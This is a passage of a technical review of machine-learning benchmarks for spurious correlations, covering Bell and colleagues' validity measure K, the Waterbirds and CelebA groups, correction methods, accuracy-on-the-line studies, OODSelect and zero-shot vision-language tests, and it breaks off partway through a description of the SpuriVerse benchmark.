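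K depends on the networks' confidence as well as their accuracy. For example, a reweighted network might give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every image in the worst group, while an ERM network does so on only 60% of them. If the ERM network gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on the remaining images, K is 0.55. If it gives a probability of 0.01, K is 1.75, although its accuracy is 60% in both cases.

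K was fairly stable. When Bell and colleagues changed the learning rate or batch size, the new values correlated with the originals at more than 0.9. When they used group DRO instead of reweighting, the correlation was 0.97. They changed the learning rate or batch size for both networks together, so those tests don't show what happens when one network is better tuned than the other.

### Why mutual information isn't enough

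Yang and colleagues had measured spurious correlations by mutual information, which is calculated from the group sizes alone:

mutual information = sum over groups of P(group) × ln[P(group) / (P(target) × P(attribute))]

This formula measures only how often the target and the attribute occur together. The mutual information in Waterbirds would stay the same if random noise replaced every background, which would leave a network no background to exploit, or if it replaced every bird, which would leave only the background to use. Bias magnitude and prevalence also ignore how easily a network can learn each attribute.

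Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of the benchmarks. K rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds. A plain grey background had the same effect as complete noise, so the result doesn't depend on networks memorising the noise. Background noise did not lower K when there was no correlation.

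Two new datasets serve as controls. Citybirds uses the Waterbirds script with streets and downtown scenes in place of water, and farms and fields in place of land. It should be about as difficult as Waterbirds, and its K is also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs of animals and plants from Asia and Europe. The continent is the spurious attribute, but a linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not identify it better than chance. The group sizes match those of Waterbirds exactly, so the mutual information is the same in both datasets. K is only 0.22, which shows that it reflects a difference between the datasets that mutual information does not.

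### Class imbalance in K

K and mutual information also give very different results on natural data:

| Dataset | Mutual information | K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 1.35 |
| MetaShift | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | 0.03 | −0.15 |

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the spurious attribute is the patient's race and gender combined. That attribute is almost unrelated to the target, yet K is slightly higher than for Waterbirds.

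A likely reason is that about 90% of the films belong to one class, and giving every group equal weight also balances the classes. A network that ignored the films would give the rarer class a probability of 10% after ordinary training and 50% after reweighting. If the worst group belonged to the rarer class, K would be ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61 even without any spurious correlation.

For CheXpert, K probably measures mostly class imbalance, although Bell and colleagues call it the task difficulty due to spurious correlation. Animals vs. Plants has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds and a low K, which suggests that imbalance isn't a serious problem for Waterbirds. But animals are easy to tell from plants, so a network doesn't need to fall back on the more common class. X-rays are harder to classify, and CheXpert's classes are more imbalanced.

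### Which benchmarks pass

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues calculated how strongly each benchmark's scores correlate with every other benchmark's. They then fitted a line to show how that correlation falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall means higher validity. For Waterbirds, the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Fall in correlation per unit of K | Requirements met |
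| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | All |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | All |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | All |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | All |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | All |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | All |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | All |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | None |
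| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | All but convergent validity |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | All but convergent validity |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | Not given | Not given | Treated as valid |

Bell and colleagues don't state thresholds for passing. ImageNetBG fails on discriminative power with a spread of 2.16 points, while MetaShift passes with 2.95. Animals vs. Plants meets the first two requirements, although its builders designed it to have no usable cue. Those two requirements alone can't identify a benchmark for spurious correlations, so the result depends on convergent validity.

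That test also has weaknesses. Each line is fitted to at most ten points. Waterbirds and Citybirds share the same birds, masks and group sizes, so they have equal K and should correlate highly with each other. This pair is a point on each benchmark's line and probably makes both lines steeper, and these two benchmarks have the highest validity scores in the table.

The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful for a different reason. Bell and colleagues say that K shouldn't be compared between image networks and language networks, and they leave CivilComments out of a later test because of this. But they base MultiNLI's failing score on a comparison with all the other datasets, most of which contain images. They also stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI to test for spurious correlations, since its builders made it for another purpose.

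ImageNetBG, a subset of ImageNet for testing reliance on backgrounds, fails partly because SubpopBench uses its nine classes as the groups, since the dataset has no background labels. The spread of 0.65 points is also hard to reconcile with SubpopBench's published results, where ERM averaged 88.4% and scored 81.0% on the worst class. Those results imply a spread of at least 2.6 points, which would still be the smallest in the table.

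Later studies support the idea that a benchmark is valid only if ERM fails on it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that ERM is often the most accurate method on popular tests of performance under changed conditions, and attributes this to test sets without harmful shifts in spurious correlations. However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that pooling varied test examples can hide subsets where spurious correlations do harm. ERM could therefore appear to do well on a benchmark such as ImageNetBG because nobody has labelled the groups on which it fails.

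### Choosing the benchmark with the closest K

A practitioner with a new dataset usually picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest averaging only over valid benchmarks, or using a more specific recipe:

1. Train an ERM network and a reweighted network on the new dataset and calculate K.
2. Find the valid benchmark with the closest K.
3. Use the method that performed best on that benchmark.

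They tested the recipe by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The average over all benchmarks favoured group DRO, and the average over valid benchmarks favoured resampling. These are the resulting worst-group accuracies:

| Treated as the new dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Method from the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark and its best method |
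| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% | CheXpert, class-balanced loss |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% | Citybirds, reweighting |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% | Waterbirds, LISA |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% | Waterbirds, LISA |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% | Colored MNIST, LISA |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% | MetaShift, resampling |
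| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% | Citybirds, reweighting |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% | NICO++, focal loss |
| Average | 71.50% | 72.33% | 71.85% | |

Bell and colleagues report that the recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. The five include a tie on NICO++, where the recipe also chose resampling. On average, the recipe beat group DRO by 0.35 points and lost to resampling by about half a point. Using resampling everywhere would therefore have worked slightly better, without calculating K.

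The result of that comparison depends on MetaShift, where the recipe was 7.7 points behind resampling. Without MetaShift, the recipe would be about half a point ahead. Colored MNIST was the closest valid benchmark to MetaShift, but it was a poor match because its K is 0.62 higher. The recipe may therefore have failed there because no valid benchmark was similar enough, rather than because the idea is wrong.

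The result on Citybirds is harder to explain. Waterbirds is nearly a copy of Citybirds and has the same K to two decimal places, yet LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, scored almost a point lower than group DRO on Citybirds.

The different choices for CheXpert and Colored MNIST also depend on a tiny difference in K between Waterbirds and Citybirds. CheXpert has a slightly higher K than either, so its closest match was Citybirds and the recipe chose reweighting. Colored MNIST has a lower K, so its closest match was Waterbirds and the recipe chose LISA. If K had been 0.01 higher for Waterbirds, both choices could have been reversed.

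Most of the other differences in the table are around a point or less and could be noise. The difference on NICO++ between resampling (35.56%) and group DRO (33.33%) could also come from a single training run. Three runs would average 35.56% if two scored 33.3% and one scored 40.0%, and 33.33% if all three scored 33.3%.

### The Dollar Street test

Dollar Street is the only dataset in this test that isn't in the benchmark pool, so it comes closest to the situation of a practitioner with new data. The task is to recognise 42 kinds of household object, and the groups are regions of the world. Earlier studies had found that vision models do much worse on photographs from outside the West.

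Each refinement of the selection rule improved worst-group accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.81% to 59.25%. The total gain is 0.6 points, and Bell and colleagues give no margin of error. The comparison also leaves out ERM, so it doesn't show whether any of the three methods was worth using.

The recipe selected focal loss based on NICO++, which has a negative K, no published score for convergent validity, and a different winner in the earlier results. Focal loss targets hard examples in general and doesn't use groups. The selection looks more like luck than a successful match between two kinds of spurious correlation.

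Bell and colleagues note that Dollar Street has a low K, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason for its regional gaps. They ask whether methods for removing spurious correlations are a useful way to reduce Western bias. K may be more useful for identifying when such methods are unlikely to help than for choosing between them.

### Practical limits

Calculating K requires group labels for both training and test data. The labels have to be accurate, because K detected the correlation less well as Bell and colleagues flipped more labels at random. For the pneumonia X-rays, a hospital label would be enough to calculate K for the hospital as a whole, but not for the scanner or the metal token separately.

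Someone who has these labels could instead set some data aside, train a few promising methods and compare their worst-group accuracy. Bell and colleagues found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and group DRO scored well and consistently across benchmarks. Trying all four takes more computing than training two networks for K, but it tests the methods on the person's own data. The recipe would be most useful when computing power is limited or the smallest group has too few examples for a reliable comparison.

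K also depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and the same cue may be easier or harder to learn for a network with different pretraining. A practitioner with a newer network would have to recalculate K for every benchmark before looking for the closest one.

### Agreement and shared design

Two benchmarks can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than on other bias tests.

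Waterbirds and Citybirds could likewise agree just because a method handles pasted birds well. Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA also share the simple kind of cue that Zhou and colleagues expect to favour methods that use group information, so agreement among these three could reflect an advantage that those methods might not have on subtler biases.

Agreement between artificial benchmarks therefore can't show that either tracks real bias. A more relevant test is to choose a method on a dataset with an injected bias, then test it on unedited photographs or X-rays. Two such tests had mixed results. Reweighting, chosen on Citybirds, scored 73.95% on CheXpert, about two points above group DRO and one point below the best method. LISA, chosen on Colored MNIST, scored 72.31% on MetaShift, well below both group DRO and resampling. The CheXpert result is also weak evidence about spurious correlations,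 because race and gender in that dataset are almost unrelated to the diagnosis.

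## Testing on data whose bias nobody injected

Researchers who doubt that injected bias is a good guide to real bias can test methods on natural data instead. They still have to decide which attribute counts as spurious, and that attribute's correlation with the label may hold throughout the test data.

### What correlates with what

Researchers collected CelebA, MultiNLI and CheXpert for other purposes and defined the groups later, using the labels or words available. CelebA has 202,599 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and two of those labels, blond hair and male, became the standard target and cue. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation to make a contradiction, so researchers define the groups by searching for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". CivilComments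 has labels for toxicity and for the identities a comment mentions.

The table shows bias magnitudes calculated from the training counts, using the measure from Wang and colleagues. For comparison, a water background in Waterbirds has a magnitude of 0.96.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Stronger cue value | Share of examples with it | Magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
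| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | Man | 42% | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | Negation word | 7% | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity | Mention of an identity | 40% | 0.01 |

MultiNLI fits Wang and colleagues' description of real bias well. Contradictions make up 76% of the examples that contain a negation word, compared with 30% of the rest, but few examples contain such a word.

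In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Mentioning an identity is thus a very weak cue for toxicity, yet ERM scored only 50.9% on the worst group in Wang and colleagues' tests. Class imbalance probably explains part of this. Only 11% of the comments are toxic, so a network that rarely predicts toxicity will do badly on toxic comments whether or not they mention an identity. CelebA is also imbalanced, with only 15% of the people blond. Even among the women, three in four are not blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the best guess.

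The choice of groups also affects the score. The counts above combine all identities into one attribute, which gives four groups. Other papers separate eight identities, such as Muslim, female and LGBTQ, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

The choice of attribute matters a lot in CheXpert. The usual attribute combines race and gender, so the size of the smallest group depends on how finely researchers divide race. The dataset also has labels for a collapsed lung and for support devices such as chest drains. If those labels are reliable, groups based on them would test for a shortcut that doctors worry about.

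### CelebA's gender label

One objection to using CelebA concerns its gender label, which records an annotator's yes-or-no judgement of a photograph. That judgement may not match the person's gender, and it leaves no room for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman, so the label can't support conclusions about how a model treats people of different genders. The objection is weaker if the test is only whether a network uses the visual features that annotators associate with men.

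Label errors are a problem for both uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Even a low error rate can mean that much of a rare group is mislabeled. If annotators had marked 1% of blond women as men, those images would make up about a sixth of the 1,387 "blond men". If they had marked 1% of dark-haired men as blond, those images would make up nearly half.

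These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a method that gives the smallest group a large weight may be training on many wrong labels. Wrong labels also make it hard to say what worst-group score a perfect classifier would get. The standard test set has only 180 blond men, so a few people could check all of their labels in an afternoon.

### Five methods and one unaltered dataset

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on five datasets. They describe the comparison as covering synthetic and real-world data, but they altered four of the datasets:

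| Dataset | Target | Cue | Source of the correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Drawn by program |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | Added to photographs |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender | Strengthened by selection |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Hospital, visible as a colour tint | Set by selection |
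| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Left as collected |

Each of the first four has 1,000 images for training and validation. In one version, the cue matches the class in 98% of them. In the second, the cue is evenly split in one class and 98% one-sided in the other. A rare group then has eight training images and two validation images, so its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose these conditions because medical data are often scarce. Earlier studies had usually tuned the methods on validation sets with plenty of examples from the rare groups.

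Follicles has 1,507 microscope images. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the egg, but mature follicles also tend to be larger:

| | Small | Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Primordial** | 776 | 155 |
| **Growing** | 117 | 459 |

A rule based only on follicle size would be right 82% of the time. The magnitude is 0.20 for small follicles and 0.30 for large ones, so every image has a fairly strong cue. This is another natural dataset that doesn't fit the claim that real bias affects few examples.

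Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset with ERM, starting from random weights, then tried five methods of correcting the network. Two were group DRO, applied after the initial training, and last-layer retraining. The other three come from explainable AI, which studies how to show what a model's predictions depend on. One, P-ClArC, finds a direction in the network's features that represents the cue and removes it. Another, RR-ClArC, uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

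The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works in four steps:

1. A generative model makes a small change to an image so that the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert or an unbiased model, decides whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, the change affected only the cue, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
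4. The network trains on the enlarged dataset.

For example, if enlarging a follicle without adding any cells changes the network's answer to "growing", the method adds the enlarged image to the training data with the label "primordial". This produces the bias-conflicting images that the original data lacked.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This is encouraging, but CFKD's teacher already has the right criterion and applies it to every generated image, whereas the other four methods get only group labels. A fairer comparison would give each method the same amount of an expert's time.

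Delzer and Bender also tested those four methods with group labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heat maps showing what influenced each prediction. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups. It may therefore work poorly in the cases where practitioners most need it, since gender in a photograph is harder to isolate on a heat map than a watermark is.

Follicles provides the only direct evidence about a correlation that the researchers did not alter, but its worst-group accuracy is also the least precise. Delzer and Bender used 10% of the images for testing, which leaves about 12 small growing follicles in the test set. One more correct answer in that group changes its accuracy by about eight points. The study therefore supports CFKD mainly for real and artificial cues whose strength the researchers chose.

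### Medical images and the transfer of winners

Larger medical comparisons are less favourable to mitigation methods. *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared eleven algorithms on nine medical-imaging datasets and found no significant improvement in fairness over ERM, whether the test data came from the training distribution or another one. The rule for choosing a model's settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm.

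The measure there was fairness between groups of patients, such as men and women, which is a different goal from removing a known shortcut. When a patient's race or sex is almost unrelated to the diagnosis, a method designed to break a correlation can do little, though networks may still use race or sex. Lab Manager describes a study in *Nature Medicine* by Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and colleagues, which linked models' ability to recognise demographic groups to their uneven performance across those groups. Retraining made the models fairer, but it worked best when the test patients were similar to the training patients, so a correction that works at one hospital may fail at another.

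Whether a method that does well on injected bias also does well on natural data depends on the method and on how the natural test differs from the training data. Group DRO also works on natural datasets with labelled groups, as Sagawa and colleagues showed on CelebA and MultiNLI. IRM did well on Colored MNIST but not on the natural datasets in DomainBed, where ERM did about as well as any other method.

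*OoD Bench* (2022) helps explain the difference. It groups benchmarks by the main kind of change between training and test data. In some, such as Colored MNIST, the correlation between cue and target changes. In others, the test data contain features that were absent in training, such as a new drawing style. A method designed for the first kind of change won't necessarily help with the second, and the paper reports that algorithms with strengths on one kind have limitations on the other.

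### When better models are better everywhere

ERM's strong results on natural benchmarks have led some researchers to doubt that spurious correlations matter much in practice. Their main evidence is a pattern that John Miller and colleagues named in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Miller's team trained many models on the same data, then tested each one on new data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. The models that did better on the first test usually did better on the second.

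To see the pattern, researchers transform the accuracies before plotting them, so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than a gain from 60% to 61%. Accuracy is on the line when every model satisfies

Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and a is a positive constant that is the same for all the models.

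The pattern can be very strong. Salaudeen and colleagues measured it on seven test sets, including tissue images from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from a new location, and the correlation between the transformed accuracies ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. If much of the models' ordinary accuracy came from a harmful cue, the most accurate models should often have done worse on the new data. On this reading, the best way to prepare a model for new conditions is to improve its ordinary accuracy.

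### Benchmarks in which the cue never does harm

Another explanation, from *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that the test data in these benchmarks don't change the cue in a way that lowers the accuracy of models that use it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a benchmark is misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the new data. For a benchmark to be well specified, a model that ignores the spurious features has to beat one that uses them.

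A small calculation shows how much the cue has to change. Suppose that a model adds two measurements, one of the target and one of the cue. In training, each averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Either measurement alone gives the right answer 84.1% of the time. If the cue's average at test is r times its training value, the accuracy of the combined model is

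accuracy = Φ((1 + r) / √2)

| Strength of the cue at test (r) | Model that uses both | Model that ignores the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (unchanged) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 (no correlation) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The cue can lose more than half of its strength and still be worth using. In a test with r = 0.7, the spurious correlation shifts and the combined model loses accuracy, but it still ranks ahead of the model that a robustness test should favour.

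Salaudeen and his co-authors prove a more general version in that paper. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line therefore fails the condition. A benchmark that doesn't show it may also fail the condition, because the pattern can disappear for other reasons.

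The two-colour Colored MNIST meets the requirement by construction, because its test environment reverses the link between colour and label. But the same test images can stop exposing a model's reliance on colour if the training data change. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a training environment in which the colours were already mostly reversed, accuracy on the reversed test environment came much closer to accuracy on the others.

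Whether Waterbirds tests a harmful shift depends on the score. Worst-group accuracy and plain accuracy on the balanced test set both penalise use of the background. The usual weighted average rewards it, because weighting each group by its share of the training set restores the training correlation. Average accuracy also rewards use of the spurious correlations in CelebA and MultiNLI, whose ordinary test sets have roughly the same correlations as their training sets. Reporting worst-group accuracy makes them tests of a harmful shift.

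*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited leading natural datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so they fail as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. The paper lists the few that don't, and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without researchers editing the data. According to Stanford HAI, the team also found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments, and warned against averaging results over several datasets, which can hide the few informative ones.

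The argument shows convincingly that most of these benchmarks are poor tests of methods for removing spurious cues. If ERM wins on a dataset where using the cue helps, the result isn't evidence for or against those methods. But the theorem can't establish how often harmful shifts happen outside benchmarks. Someone who believes they are rare could accept the proof and still argue that the audited datasets are a fair sample of real shifts. If so, excluding every dataset that shows accuracy on the line would make the problem look more common than it is.

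That reply is less reassuring when the bias comes from chest drains. A model that uses drains to detect collapsed lungs could do well on average at a second hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no drain and may be a small part of the test set.

### Finding the subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such hidden failures with a method called OODSelect. It needs no information about the content of the examples:

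1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size in which the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.

The program can't try every subset, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen subset size. It uses 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose the settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations.

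The table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of −0.3 or below. They also calculated a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

| Test set | Subset size | Share of the test set | Correlation, whole set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
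| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models are the most impressive case. They learned from four collections, including CheXpert, to distinguish films with any abnormality from films with none, and the test films came from a fifth collection. In a subset of 50,000 films, or 70% of the test set, the correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation was −0.87.

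In two rows of the table, PACS and the fifth Camelyon hospital, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the reversal. These rows are exceptions to Salaudeen and colleagues' statement that the rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Ghassemi, a co-author, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations don't show that the model does badly on up to three quarters of patients, though the quote is easy to read that way.

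### Can selection create the reversal by itself?

Selecting test images by which models fail on them can make a small reversal look very large. Suppose that, out of 100 images, two models are both right on 70, only the better model is right on 20, and only the weaker one is right on 10. The better model wins by 90 to 80. Removing 15 of the 20 images that only the better model gets right leaves 85, of which it gets 75 right and the weaker model gets 80. The better model could then be reported as worse on a subset containing 85% of the images, although it did worse on only 10 individual images.

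The same can happen with thousands of models. Examples that nearly all of them get right make the subset larger without changing the direction of the correlation. The share of the test set in the table is therefore an upper limit that depends on how many harmless examples the search can include, not an estimate of how many examples a spurious cue affects.

Luck is a less likely explanation, because the correlations in the table come from models that played no part in the selection. If weaker models had got certain images right only by chance, new models wouldn't repeat the pattern. For the X-rays, a reversal also remained when the models used for selection and testing had different architectures, such as ResNets and vision transformers, though its strength changed. Random subsets of the same size kept strongly positive correlations. So there do seem to be examples on which models with higher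 ordinary accuracy consistently do worse.

Those examples don't have to involve a spurious cue. Wrong labels would have the same effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. Labelling rules could also be responsible, since the five X-ray collections follow different guidelines, and a model that has learned one set well may be marked wrong on borderline films under another.

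Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by looking at the examples that the models most often got wrong, and they report correlations near zero. But a small subset that every model gets wrong will always have a correlation of zero, because the models' accuracies on it don't differ. In larger subsets, the hardest examples sometimes showed a reversal. The correlation for the 5,000 hardest X-rays was −0.40, far weaker than the −0.98 for the 5,000 that OODSelect chose. In VLCS, the 800 hardest images had a correlation of −0.23, which is hard to distinguish from OODSelect's −0.33 with standard errors of about 0.17.

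Another of their results counts against wrong labels as the main cause. They tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on these datasets, and found strongly positive correlations on the selected subsets (0.94 for the X-rays). If the labels were simply wrong, better vision-language models should have done worse there too. The reversal may therefore come from something that models learn from the original training data, perhaps a spurious cue or a labelling rule. This evidence would be weak if the vision-language models were close to guessing, because a preference for the more common answer would raise their accuracy on both sets of X-rays.

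In the patient records, the share of films without any abnormality is almost the same for the X-ray subset as for the whole test set (39% and 38%), so a change in the mix of classes doesn't explain the reversal. Pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, are more common in the subset (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients by sex and race differs too. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The seven-point difference can't establish that by itself, because the subset could include the pleural cases those models happened to get wrong and leave out the others.

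The reported correlations came from new models, but these were tested on the same films that OODSelect had selected. A more demanding test would run OODSelect on half of the patients, use their records to describe the selected subset, and then check whether better models also do worse on everyone in the other half who fits the description. If they did, a hospital could use the description to identify patients the model might fail on before seeing it fail.

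## Testing large pretrained models

A network trained on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds learns its bias from the benchmark's training set. A large pretrained model has instead learned correlations from web images and text that nobody has fully inspected. Researchers often test such a model *zero-shot*, meaning without training it on any of the benchmark's examples. They use only the test set, so the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set has no effect on the result, and they have to guess that pretraining linked waterbirds with water. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which biases a vision-language model has picked up, and that finding them is still an open problem.

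### Waterbirds without its training set

*SpurLens* reports zero-shot results on Waterbirds for three open language models that also accept images. The prompt lists the kinds of bird that Sagawa and colleagues counted as waterbirds, then asks whether the image contains a waterbird.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
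| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

The researchers see these gaps as a clear sign of spurious correlations, but they doubt the results apply to ordinary use, partly because the pictures look artificial.

The artificial look can't easily explain the whole pattern, because every image contains a pasted bird, yet all three models did worse on both kinds of bird when the background didn't match. It could explain part of the pattern, since a gull in a bamboo forest looks stranger than a gull at sea. The wording of the question is another problem, because "yes" can be correct for a landbird image with a stray waterbird in the background.

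Worst-group accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers "yes". Llama wrongly reported a waterbird in 29% of the images of landbirds on land, and Qwen in 4%. Changing the background from land to water raised the rate of "yes" answers by about 23 percentage points for both models, averaged over the two kinds of bird. They seem to rely on the background equally, although worst-group accuracy is 39% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. For LLaVA, the increase was 34 points.

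*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a pretrained CLIP, the image-and-caption model, had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 44.9% on Waterbirds. Surprisingly, ERM training on the biased set raised this to 54.4%. The training may have helped by teaching the model what counts as a waterbird, in which case part of the low zero-shot score is due to the model's unfamiliarity with the category.

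The worst group can change too. On CelebA, where blond men are usually the worst group, Qwen2-VL classified 96.6% of them correctly without any training on the task. It did worst on women without blond hair (74.8%).

### Searching ordinary photographs for cues

The main method in *SpurLens* uses photographs instead of artificial images. The researchers use GPT-4 to list objects and backgrounds that often appear with a target object, and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each one is present. They then compare a model's answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. For a fire hydrant, for example, they can compare answers on street scenes with answers on photographs taken elsewhere.

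For each target, they report the cue with the largest effect. These are the averages on COCO:

| Model | Finds the object, cue present | Finds the object, cue absent | False detections, cue present | False detections, cue absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

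Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family, has smaller gaps than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but larger ones on 100 ImageNet classes, where its recognition drops by 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL. The researchers warn against comparing models directly, because the search doesn't always find each model's strongest cue. Picking the largest of many measured effects also exaggerates its size, although they found that the effects were larger than random rankings would produce.

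Natural photographs also have a weakness as a test, because the object's appearance can change along with the background. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden, whereas a bird pasted onto a new background stays the same.

But editing an image can also cause errors. When the researchers removed the part of each COCO image that contained the object, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 15.1% of the images with few cues, compared with 1.8% of unedited photographs without the object. The outline of the missing region may have revealed what the object was, but the result still supports their caution about artificial pictures.

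### Starting from a model's own errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), used a model's mistakes to find the cues. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks, and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o looked for errors that a spurious cue could explain and suggested what the cue was. It accepted 1,717 errors, and human reviewers agreed on 194.
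3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator made ten pictures of each.
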